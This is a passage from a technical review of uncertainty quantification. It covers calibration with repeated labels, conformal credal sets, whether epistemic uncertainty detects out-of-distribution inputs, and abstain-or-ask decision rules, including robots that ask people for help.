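In the experiment, the share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and for malformed responses it occasionally did so by a factor of 10,000. Calibration is much harder to achieve over all pairs of possible texts than over pairs of ten labels.

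### Higher-order calibration

Pairs give the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but entropy depends on their whole distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, higher-order calibration. A model is higher-order calibrated if each second-order distribution it outputs matches the distribution of true label distributions across all inputs that receive that output. The model's second-order distribution should put all its weight on 1/2 for the ambiguous scans, and half on 0 and half on 1 for the clear ones.

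This partly answers the objection that a second-order distribution has nothing real to match. The true probability is fixed at each input, but it varies across the inputs that a model treats alike, and that variation is a fact about the world. If the property holds, two guarantees follow without any assumption about the data distribution:

- The expected conditional entropy equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the group.
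- The mutual information equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean.

Both are averages over the group. If half the coins in the group are fair and the rest are two-headed or two-tailed, the aleatoric estimate is 0.5 bits for every coin, although the true value is 1 bit for the fair coins and 0 for the others. The guarantee also holds for a model that lumps very different inputs together, but such a model has high epistemic uncertainty even if its parameters are perfectly determined.

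The number of labels needed depends on the measure of uncertainty. With k labels per input, you can estimate the first k moments of the true probabilities, meaning the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. Two labels are therefore enough for measures based on p(1 − p), such as variance. Shannon entropy isn't a polynomial, so estimating it takes more labels as the required accuracy increases. For the full distribution, the remaining error shrinks like 1/√k. With two classes and 100 labels per input, it is at most 0.05 on the probability scale, apart from calibration error.

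The simplest way to achieve the property is to take an existing classifier, group the inputs by its predictions, and record the labels of held-out examples in each group. The theory gives the following sufficient numbers of examples per group for a distance of 0.1 from the true distribution of label counts, with 95% confidence:

| Classes | Labels per example | Examples per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 1,000 |
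| 10 | 2 | about 8,200 |
| 10 | 10 | about 12.8 million |

These are worst-case figures. In practice, Ahdritz and colleagues divided CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence, and calibrated with only 5,000 images. Their aleatoric estimates became more accurate as they used more labels per image, and going beyond two labels clearly helped. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views or close crops that people recognized easily. The most aleatoric images were mostly blurred or ambiguous, though a few looked clear and annotators had still disagreed about them.

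### Calibrating a set of distributions

Ordinary conformal prediction can also use repeated labels. If the calibration labels are majority votes, the guarantee applies to the majority vote. Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which Stutz and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead draws calibration labels at random from each input's annotations. Disagreement among the annotations then affects the threshold, but the method still returns a single set of labels.

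One way to separate the two uncertainties is to calibrate a credal set that contains the true label distribution at a chosen rate. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) scores a candidate distribution by averaging the conformity of its labels, and keeps every distribution whose score passes a threshold. The coverage guarantee holds, but averaging can lose information in the model's prediction. If the model gives two labels 1/2 each and a label's score is its predicted probability, every candidate distribution scores 1/2. The credal set then contains either all distributions or none, even when the two labels are equally likely.

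A distance avoids this problem. Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, use a recipe from their earlier work:

1. For each calibration input, measure the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the annotators' distribution. With two labels, this is the difference in the probability of either one.
2. Find the threshold q for coverage 1 − ε in the usual way.
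3. For a new input, return all distributions within a distance q of the prediction.

The set contains the new input's label distribution with probability at least 1 − ε. But like the interval from a plain residual, it has the same radius for every input, so it doesn't show where epistemic uncertainty is high.

The recipe also treats the annotators' distribution as the truth, which matters when there are few annotators. Suppose every input is a fair coin and the model correctly predicts 1/2. With three labels per input, all three agree a quarter of the time, and the observed distribution is then 1/2 away from the prediction. The 90% threshold is therefore 1/2, and the credal set contains every possible probability. With 50 labels, the set would still extend 0.12 in each direction. Sampling noise in the labels appears as epistemic uncertainty, whereas using the product of two separate labels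 cancels this noise.

### From a credal set to the smallest label set

A user who needs a set of labels must still choose one that works for every distribution in the credal set. Javanmardi and colleagues do this with Bernoulli prediction sets, which include each label k with some probability b_k. Given a credal set made of all mixtures of several distributions π, such as an ensemble's predictions, they solve

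minimize Σ b_k, subject to Σ b_k π_k ≥ 1 − α for every π

The sum Σ b_k is the expected set size. It is provably the smallest expected size of any set, random or not, that covers the label with probability 1 − α under every distribution in the credal set. Shrinking the credal set cannot increase this minimum.

Suppose one network gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for fox squirrel, 0.4 for gray fox and 0 for marten, another gives 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and the prediction set must have 90% coverage under both. The set with the smallest expected size always includes fox squirrel and includes each of the other labels 75% of the time, so its expected size is 2.5. If both networks gave the first prediction, the expected size would be 1.75, so the disagreement adds 0.75 labels. A set built from the average prediction could also have an expected size of 2.5 by always including fox squirrel and gray fox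 and including marten half the time, but its coverage would be only 80% if the second network is right.

The credal set separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but the size of the final label set still can't distinguish the gambler's coins. For a 90% coverage target, the expected size is 1.8 whether the credal set contains only the fair coin or every possible coin.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what is known about the credal sets. If they always contain the true distribution, coverage holds at every input. If they contain it for a share 1 − ε of inputs, coverage holds for at least that share. For credal sets about which nothing is known, Javanmardi and colleagues tune the threshold on calibration inputs with known label distributions. Coverage of at least 1 − α then holds at a new input with probability 1 − β.

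Ordinary conformal prediction can also provide this last guarantee, without repeated labels. Sets with 99% marginal coverage must have at least 90% coverage at at least 90% of inputs, because otherwise they would miss more than 1% of labels overall. Label distributions can still help by making the sets smaller.

In experiments with 90% targets, credal sets came from ensembles and the datasets covered photographs (CIFAR-10), the logical relation between two sentences (ChaosNLI) and the quality of MRI scans (QualityMRI):

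| Dataset | Inputs with enough coverage, before → after tuning | Set size, before → after | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52% → 90% | 1.09 → 1.45 | 10 |
| ChaosNLI | 61% → 91% | 2.00 → 2.40 | 3 |
| QualityMRI | 33% → 94% | 1.36 → 1.93 | 2 |

On the MRI scans, meeting the guarantee required nearly always returning both labels. Tuning on single labels instead worked on ChaosNLI (90%) but made no difference on CIFAR-10. The distance recipe had a different drawback, since raising the coverage of its credal sets on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 90% increased the average number of labels from 1.72 to 6.55.

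### Whether the disagreement is the right noise

Repeated labels are easiest to get when people or machines can produce them on demand. Several annotators can label one image, an instrument can measure one sample twice, and a language model can answer one prompt many times. Ahdritz and colleagues mention the language model case for distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a large one. But a health outcome occurs only once per patient, and specialized fields may lack annotators. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* concludes that the difficulty of collecting label distributions severely limits the method in that field.

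The labels must also be independent given the input. If the second doctor sees the first one's answer, the two will agree on ambiguous scans, and the pair calculation will count noise as epistemic uncertainty. Asking the same person twice can have the same effect. Careless mistakes inflate the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because they make a clear scan look ambiguous.

Even independent annotations measure only how annotators vary. Caprio and colleagues note that the coverage guarantee refers to the distribution obtained by aggregating annotations, and assumes the same annotators for calibration and new inputs. That distribution is the right target for a model that predicts how people will label a photograph, but it may not be for one that predicts a medical outcome. If every radiologist calls a certain kind of tumor benign but 10% of such tumors later spread, pairs of readings would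 show no noise, although the patient's outcome is uncertain. Similarly, if a large language model always gives the same wrong answer, resampling it shows that the answer is predictable but doesn't reveal that it is wrong.

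## Does epistemic uncertainty reveal out-of-distribution inputs?

The guarantees from repeated labels hold only for inputs from the same source as the labeled ones. A deployed model may receive out-of-distribution inputs, such as scans from a new machine or photographs of an animal absent from the training classes. Many researchers expect epistemic uncertainty to reveal such inputs, reasoning that plausible models must agree near the training data but can disagree far from it. *probly* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods, describes an input from a never-seen distribution as the prototypical case of ignorance.

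### When distance produces disagreement

A Gaussian process can behave exactly as expected. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe a common version in which the function's values at two inputs a distance d apart have covariance exp(−d²/2ℓ²). The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function can change. Before any data, the variance is 1 everywhere. After one measurement with a noise variance of 0.01, the variance at a distance d from the measured input is

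1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)/1.01

The Gaussian process's epistemic variance is 0.01 at the measured input, 0.64 one length scale away and 0.98 two length scales away. Far from the data the process returns to its prior, so a high epistemic variance marks distant inputs.

But Bayes' rule alone does not ensure that epistemic uncertainty is higher far from the data; this behavior comes from the prior. D'Angelo and Henning imagine a hypothesis space with only two functions, which differ at every input. Observations from one small region can identify the correct function, and epistemic uncertainty then vanishes everywhere, even far from the data.

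Neural networks can make confident predictions far from their training data. Many are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the logits by ten. Suppose two ensemble members give the same class logits of 1 and 3 at an input x, or probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95. At 10x the logits are 10 and 30, so both probabilities are almost 1. Mutual information falls from 0.07 bits to 0.00002, and total entropy from 0.63 bits to 0.0004, so both scores make the input look safer even though it is now far from the data. *Know Your Limits* (2020) concludes that uncertainty estimates from ReLU classifiers do not reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs, and Toure and Stephens cite it when they caution against treating mutual information as a universally reliable detector.

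Epistemic uncertainty can fail to reveal out-of-distribution inputs even when inference is exact. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible, and found that common architectures gave uncertainties that did not reflect where the training data lay. Results for finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were consistent with this. Some unusual units, such as cosine units, give a covariance that depends largely on the distance between inputs, but D'Angelo and Henning warn of a trade-off, because prior knowledge that helps a model generalize also tends to make it confident away from the data. For instance, a model whose prior encodes a yearly cycle should be confident about a year outside its training data.

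*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary classifiers. It tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network architecture and found that, among the most accurate versions, advanced data augmentation and regularization made out-of-distribution detection worse.

### Unusual, unknown or wrong

Someone who wants to detect strange inputs may be asking whether the input comes from a new source, whether the model has learned little about such inputs, or whether the prediction will be wrong. These questions can have different answers. Suppose a gambler can tell coins apart only by their metal. She has tossed thousands of copper coins and found them fair, but she has never tossed a silver one, though silver coins are just as common in her collection. She guesses heads every time.

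| Next coin | From a new source? | Is she ignorant of its bias? | How often is "heads" wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copper, fair | No | No | Half the time |
| Silver, secretly two-headed | No | Yes | Never |
| Her first gold coin, visibly two-headed | Yes | No | Never |
| Copper from a new mint, secretly two-tailed | Yes | Yes, but she doesn't know it | Always |

Her mutual information for the silver coin is 0.28 bits if she considers every bias equally likely. For the other three coins, it is practically zero. Mutual information therefore misses both coins from new sources and flags a familiar kind of coin on which her guess is always right. No detector that examines only appearance can find the new copper coin, because it looks exactly like the old ones.

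Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, object to evaluating epistemic uncertainty only by out-of-distribution detection. Whether an input comes from a new source doesn't depend on the model, but epistemic uncertainty should reflect how well a particular model generalizes. They expect it to be high only for out-of-distribution inputs on which the model performs worse. By this standard, a low score for the gold coin is correct.

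### The argument of Li and colleagues

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes most detectors built on classifiers because they don't measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Some measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to assign. Others measure how far the input's features, the values in the network's last hidden layer, are from those of the training data.

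Feature distance can fail to reveal a new class that resembles a known one. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had learned no features that separate dogs from cats, so the two classes overlapped almost entirely in feature space. The Mahalanobis score, which measures feature distance, had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random out-of-distribution input above a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

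Label uncertainty is an unreliable sign of out-of-distribution inputs because it can be high for ordinary inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects and could have several correct labels, so a classifier should be uncertain about them. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. They also set thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, and these accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average. Their test on text is less convincing. A language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs accepted over 95% of the pairs from another, but both collections use the same three labels, so low uncertainty is appropriate if the model still labels the new pairs correctly.

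They also argue that epistemic uncertainty can't be the right measure of whether an input is out-of-distribution, because with unlimited in-distribution data the posterior collapses to a point and the uncertainty disappears, even though out-of-distribution inputs still exist. In their demonstration, a Bayesian last layer got worse at detecting these inputs as its training set grew, until it was little better than a layer with fixed weights.

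The conclusion is right for that model, but its premise fails for some others. A linear layer on fixed features has few parameters, and enough ordinary data can determine them all. Now consider a Gaussian process with the rougher covariance exp(−d/ℓ). Even if unlimited data determine the function up to the edge of the training region, the variance at a distance d beyond the edge is 1 − exp(−2d/ℓ), or 0.86 at one length scale. Ordinary data remove epistemic uncertainty about strange inputs only if the model's assumptions connect the two. The gold coin remains a problem even for this more flexible model, because epistemic uncertainty can be low for a new input.

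Modeling the inputs directly doesn't guarantee the best detection either. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and out-of-distribution inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Ranking inputs by how unlikely they are under a perfect model of the ordinary inputs treats values far from 0 in either direction as suspicious, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking them from low to high gives 0.92, because the out-of-distribution inputs tend to have higher values. The best detector depends on what the out-of-distribution inputs are like, and the training data don't contain that information.

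Adding out-of-distribution examples to training as an extra class helps only if later out-of-distribution inputs resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It classified bottles and cans as out-of-distribution, but not hamsters or mice.

### Replies to the argument

Some apparent failures come from badly constructed tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents to memos, a supposedly new class that the model had seen in training. The detector correctly scored memos as familiar. After he removed them from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911.

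However, his corrected tests also support Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on labeled examples of the strange inputs separated them from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those examples matched it. Li and colleagues found the same kind of gap on ImageNet. When they used the strange images to select the most informative feature directions, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions selected for one set of strange images made detection worse on others. The features often contain the information needed to detect strange inputs, but a detector can't identify the relevant directions in advance.

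One argument in favor of epistemic uncertainty is that it ought to help particularly when data are limited. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores outperformed the corresponding non-Bayesian ones with 5,000 training examples or fewer. This fits the account by Li and colleagues, in which the advantage shrinks as data accumulate.

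*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* defends mutual information more cautiously. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, mutual information had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.87 across three out-of-distribution image sets and three ways of approximating the posterior. In all nine combinations, it beat epistemic measures derived from squared error and zero-one loss, though its lead over the squared-error measure was narrow. But the paper warns, citing Li and colleagues, that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift. The comparison also left out total entropy and expected conditional entropy, so it can't show that isolating the epistemic part helped.

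### Which score detects best

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares total entropy with mutual information on the same predictions. It uses ensembles of four networks trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data. Besides a deep ensemble, it tests a kind with fewer parameters, whose members share most of a pretrained network's weights and differ mainly in a small set of scaling factors.

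| Ensemble | AUROC, total entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Singular value ensemble | 0.839 | 0.827 |

The paper describes mutual information as the more informative score for this task, but its results are mixed. Total entropy gave a slightly lower false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate for both ensembles. All the figures come from a single run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

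Christensen and colleagues held out three classes each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, trained networks of different sizes on the rest, and used the held-out classes as out-of-distribution inputs. Expected conditional entropy, the aleatoric term, often detected these inputs better than mutual information, the epistemic term. Detection improved in larger networks even though both estimates shrank, which is possible because AUROC depends only on how the estimates rank the inputs.

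A two-member ensemble shows how this can happen. Suppose both members give an unfamiliar image a probability of 0.55 for one of two classes, while for an ordinary image they give 0.99 and 0.90. The aleatoric estimate is higher for the unfamiliar image (0.99 bits) than for the ordinary one (0.27 bits). The epistemic estimate is lower for the unfamiliar image (0 bits against 0.03) because both members give it the same probability. The aleatoric estimate works as a detector here because it includes some uncertainty that is actually epistemic.

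This advantage depends on ordinary inputs being mostly clear. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) shows scenes in which a deep ensemble's total entropy was high along the ambiguous but ordinary border between a sidewalk and vegetation, and the ensemble missed an unfamiliar placard. The paper's epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.91, though it also tended to be high for ordinary fences, poles and cyclists. The two scores came from different models, so the improvement may not be due to the epistemic measure alone.

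Feature distance does well when strange inputs look very different from the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested classifiers that each cover a single domain. The table gives the average share of strange inputs from other domains that passed as ordinary, at a threshold accepting 95% of ordinary inputs:

| Score | Strange inputs missed |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 26% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 35% |
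| Energy, a score computed from the logits | 53% |

Using features from a separate "teacher" network reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 1%, but the same features missed 81% of inputs from new classes within the same domain. The features that best detect a different domain can therefore miss most inputs from new classes in a familiar one.

Results on images may not carry over to other data either. According to *MOOD* (2026), detectors commonly exceed an AUROC of 0.85 on image benchmarks, but the best one that needed no out-of-distribution examples averaged 0.531 on networks that predict material properties. Users therefore have to choose among entropy, disagreement and distance by testing them on the kind of shift they expect.

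### Small conformal sets for strange inputs

An input from a different source is not exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the conformal coverage guarantee no longer applies. Suppose a model's residuals have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the calibration data, so its 90% interval is ±1.64. If a new measuring device shifts every outcome by 3, the interval keeps its width but contains the outcome only 9% of the time.

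Conformal classification can fail completely on out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose an animal classifier's prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15, and the classifier gives "marten" a probability of 0.97 for a photograph of an airplane. The set contains only "marten", and a single-label set would normally indicate a clear case. Coverage on airplanes is zero at any target error rate because "airplane" is not one of the classifier's labels. If 10% of inputs were airplanes and coverage on the rest stayed at 90%, overall coverage would be 81%.

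An empty prediction set can warn that an input is out of distribution. The set is empty when every label has a conformal p-value of at most α. For an ordinary input, the true label's p-value is that low with probability at most α, so the false warning rate is also at most α. But with the cutoff of 0.15, a classifier with six or fewer labels never returns an empty set, because at least one label must have a probability of 1/6 or more. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* points out that raising the largest p-value to 1, as its credal sets require, removes this warning. It suggests reporting the original largest p-value separately as credibility, its traditional name.

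### Conformal p-values for outliers

A more direct test ignores labels. The user chooses any score a(x) that should be high for strange inputs, such as mutual information or feature distance, and computes it for n ordinary inputs that were not used to build the score. For a new input x, the p-value has the same form as for a label:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ a(x)) / (n + 1)

The test flags x if p(x) ≤ α. Its null hypothesis is that x is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, so a flag is evidence that x comes from a different source, not that the prediction will be wrong.

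With n = 500 and α = 0.05, the test flags an input when at most 24 calibration scores are at least as high as the input's score. If there are no ties, the false-alarm rate is 25/501, or 4.99%, by the same ranking argument as for coverage. The smallest possible p-value is 1/501, so with α = 0.001 this test could never flag an input.

Calibration also provides a usable threshold for mutual information when its absolute size means little. Even if a large network's estimates are all tiny, the test compares each one with that network's normal values.

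But the argument uses only the scores of ordinary inputs, so it says nothing about how often the test detects strange ones. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while strange inputs have the same variance but a different mean. With α = 0.05 and a large calibration set:

| Mean score of strange inputs | AUROC | False alarms | Strange inputs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
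| 2 | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 5% | 26% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 5% |
| −1 | 0.24 | 5% | 0.4% |

The last row could describe the two ReLU networks, whose disagreement shrinks far from the data. The guarantee holds in every row, even those where the test is useless.

Like marginal coverage, the false-alarm rate is an average, so a test with a 5% rate could flag every patient with a condition that makes up 5% of a hospital's ordinary cases. The rate also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are strange and the test uses the best score in the table. It detects 64 of them but also flags about 495 ordinary inputs, so about 11% of its alarms are correct.

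## When does the distinction change whether to abstain or ask for help?

When an input is flagged as uncertain, the usual options are to predict anyway, abstain, or ask for help. The choice between predicting and abstaining depends only on total uncertainty. The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when a helper can remove one kind but not the other.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong prediction costs 10, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining always costs 3. The best policy follows in three steps:

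1. If the likeliest label has probability m under the posterior predictive distribution, predicting that label has an expected cost of 10(1 − m).
2. Abstaining costs 3 whatever the label turns out to be.
3. The decision on one input doesn't affect the cost of any other, so choosing the cheaper action for each input gives the lowest average cost.

The system should therefore abstain when 10(1 − m) is more than 3, that is, when m is below 0.7. For any other loss, it should abstain when the lowest expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Chow published this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

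If a system can only predict or abstain, the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty doesn't change its decision. The expected loss of a prediction depends only on the averaged probabilities, so a coin of unknown bias leads to the same decision as a fair coin if its probability of heads averages one half.

The rule needs accurate probabilities. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes the common approach of plugging a model's estimated probabilities into the formula. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal if those estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.75 to melanoma in cases where the true rate is 0.6, it will predict melanoma because 0.75 is above the threshold of 0.7, even though predicting has an average loss of 4. Raising the threshold above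 0.75 for melanoma alone would make it abstain in those cases.

### What an expert can change

Now add an expert who knows the true probabilities, though not the outcome, and charges 1. After hearing from the expert, the system can still predict or abstain. If p_θ is the prediction of one plausible model and the expert might confirm any of them, then

expected cost of asking = 1 + E_θ[min(10(1 − max p_θ), 3)]

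Suppose a wrong prediction has a loss of 10, abstaining has a loss of 3, and asking an expert adds a loss of 1. If every model gives a label a probability of 0.5, predicting has an expected loss of 5. The expert can only confirm the 0.5, so the system would still abstain after asking, for a total loss of 4. It should therefore abstain immediately. If half of the models give the label 0.95 and half give it 0.05, predicting still has an expected loss of 5, but the expert will reveal which half is right. The system can then predict with a 5% error rate, so asking first has an expected loss of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is lower than the loss from abstaining.

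| Models' probabilities for one of two labels | Mutual information (bits) | Predict | Abstain | Ask | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Abstain |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0.71 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | Ask |
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.28 | 5 | 3 | 3.1 | Abstain |
| Half 0.99, half 0.71 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | Predict |

The last two rows show that disagreement between models is not by itself a reason to ask. For the coin of unknown bias, the expert will often report a chance near 1/2, so asking reduces the expected loss by slightly less than the penalty for asking. In the last row, the system should predict the same label whichever model is right, so the expert's answer can't improve the decision.

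If the system can't abstain, its expected loss is the aleatoric part plus the epistemic part when it predicts, and the aleatoric part plus the fee when it asks. The aleatoric part is the same in both cases, so the system should ask when the epistemic part exceeds the fee. This matches the rule in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, which rejects an input when the expected regret is higher than a fixed rejection cost.

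Franc and Paplhám tested that rule on random cubic curves with noise that varied across inputs, averaging over 3,000 trials. Ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest regret on the accepted inputs at every training-set size. Total uncertainty did almost as well with little data, when most of the uncertainty was epistemic, but with more data it increasingly ranked inputs by their noise. The result confirms the theory, but the conditions were favorable because the posterior was exact and the score was regret, the quantity the rule minimizes.

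An approximate posterior can split the uncertainty incorrectly and lead the system to the wrong action. The ensemble of linear classifiers gave every label a probability of 1/2, although two features fully determined it. The system would therefore abstain at a cost of 3, when an expert who knew the pattern would have given the answer for 1. The opposite mistake occurs when models disagree strongly about the chance of heads for a fair coin. The system then asks the expert, who reports that the chance is 1/2, and still abstains, at a total cost of 4 instead of 3.

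The conclusion also depends on what the helper can find out. Suppose that all models correctly say 0.5, but the helper can run a new laboratory test that identifies the right label 95% of the time. The expected loss from asking is now 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the same as when the models disagreed. Asking would be better than abstaining for any test with an accuracy above 80%. The uncertainty was aleatoric given the original measurements, but the test can reduce it by adding a new measurement. A helper who has seen only the models' training data may be unable to resolve even epistemic uncertainty. As with expected uncertainty reduction, someone has to specify which information is available before calling uncertainty "reducible" can guide a decision.

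### Matching the measure to the task

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* extends Chow's result to systems that must rank inputs without knowing the penalty for abstaining. The usual test measures a model's average loss when it answers its k least uncertain inputs, abstaining on the rest, and then averages that loss over all values of k. The paper proves that ranking inputs from lowest to highest expected loss minimizes this score, because inputs ranked earlier count in more of the averages.

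Ranking inputs with expected losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 from lowest to highest gives running averages of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, for a score of 0.18. Swapping the last two inputs raises the score to 0.25, which is worse. The best ranking therefore uses total uncertainty, measured with the loss the user cares about. Many papers evaluate epistemic or aleatoric estimates on this task, although neither is suited to it.

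The choice of loss can also change which inputs to abstain on. Suppose one image has class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second has higher entropy (1.37 bits against 1), but the first is more likely to receive a wrong label (50% against 40%). A user who wants the fewest errors should therefore abstain on the first rather than the second. With a random forest predicting types of forest cover, each of three losses was lowest when the uncertainty measure used the same loss, and the difference was largest for zero-one loss.

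In the paper's active learning experiments, the epistemic measure derived from zero-one loss needed the fewest labels on handwritten digits and on images of tissue and blood cells. This measure ignores disagreement that leaves the predicted label unchanged, as with the models at 0.99 and 0.71. The experiments also scored the final classifiers by zero-one loss, so the result may be another benefit of matching the measure to the evaluation. Someone who needed accurate probabilities might want labels for examples that this measure would not select.

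Because mutual information did best on strange inputs, the paper concludes that no single measure suits every task. It warns that all these gains depend on a reasonably faithful second-order distribution.

### Routing cases by type of uncertainty

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to choose among four responses. Its system, CREDENCE, first predicts concepts that people can interpret, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and then predicts the overall rating from them. Five small networks on top of one shared language model predict each concept, and the variance among their predictions is the epistemic estimate. A separate output, trained on how much human annotators disagreed, gives the aleatoric estimate.

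Splitting each estimate at its median yields four groups of reviews. The last column applies the costs from the expert example, with 10 for an error:

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Proposed response | Accuracy | Expected cost of predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% | 2.1 |
| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | Human review | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% | 3.5 |

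With an abstention penalty of 3, Chow's rule would automate both groups with low epistemic uncertainty and abstain on the other two, so the aleatoric estimate would change nothing. The proposed routing sends the most accurate group to human reviewers and automates a less accurate one, which makes little sense if the aim is to prevent errors. Mukherjee and colleagues instead send that group to reviewers to show people the cases where reasonable readers may disagree. Collecting training data is meant to help future reviews, so the current review still needs an answer.

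The aleatoric estimate has better support than the epistemic one. Its correlation with annotator disagreement on the restaurant reviews was as high as 0.785, compared with 0.356 for the best existing method. Much of this advantage comes from training on disagreement labels, since the best version trained without them reached 0.523. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of only about 0.3 with errors.

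Mukherjee and colleagues also replaced the most uncertain concepts with their true values. On a set of film reviews, correcting the five concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy by 19.1 percentage points, while correcting the five with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised it by 2.1. So a person's input may help more where the aleatoric estimate is high, if that person can supply the right value. They report a similar gap on the restaurant reviews (18.7 against 6.4 points), but it is hard to interpret because that dataset has only four concepts, and correcting the top five would correct all of them under either ranking. They did not test whether collecting data for the group with high epistemic uncertainty would reduce its errors, or whether the four-way routing uses fewer resources than a rule based on total uncertainty.

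### Robots that ask when several options remain

Conformal prediction offers a simpler rule for asking. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan:

1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here."
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, which gives a probability for each.
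3. A conformal threshold, computed from 400 example scenarios with known answers, determines which options stay in the set.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the person always answers correctly, the plan fails only when the right option is missing from the set, so the coverage guarantee also applies to the share of correct plans. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gives to a correct step. This avoids assuming that successive steps are exchangeable, which the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes is less plausible in sequential settings. The scenarios still have to come from the same source.

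In an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%, a robot that never asked for help chose the right plan 62% of the time. With KnowNo, it chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of the tasks. An uncalibrated method, which added options until their probabilities reached a set total, needed help in 81% of the tasks to choose the right plan as often. The robot using KnowNo completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that every chosen action succeeds and that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly.

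The size of the prediction set cannot show why several options remain. Suppose a user asks for "the bowl" to go in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A planner that accounts for the danger of metal may keep only the plastic bowl. One that does not may keep both, as it would if both bowls were plastic and the instruction were ambiguous. When Ren and colleagues replaced their planner with GPT-3.5, an older language model with a bias toward certain answer letters, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. The tasks were no more ambiguous than before, so the weaker planner caused the extra requests.

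The distinction may not matter for a single decision, because the user can often answer in either case. It matters to a developer choosing between improving the planner and prompting users for clearer instructions. The rule also ignores the loss from asking. With a threshold of 0.15, the robot asks a question when two options are at 0.84 and 0.16, just as it does when both are at 0.5. If an error has a loss of 10 and a question has a loss of 2, the robot should act in the first case, where the expected loss from acting is 1.6.

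### Separating an unclear request from an incapable robot

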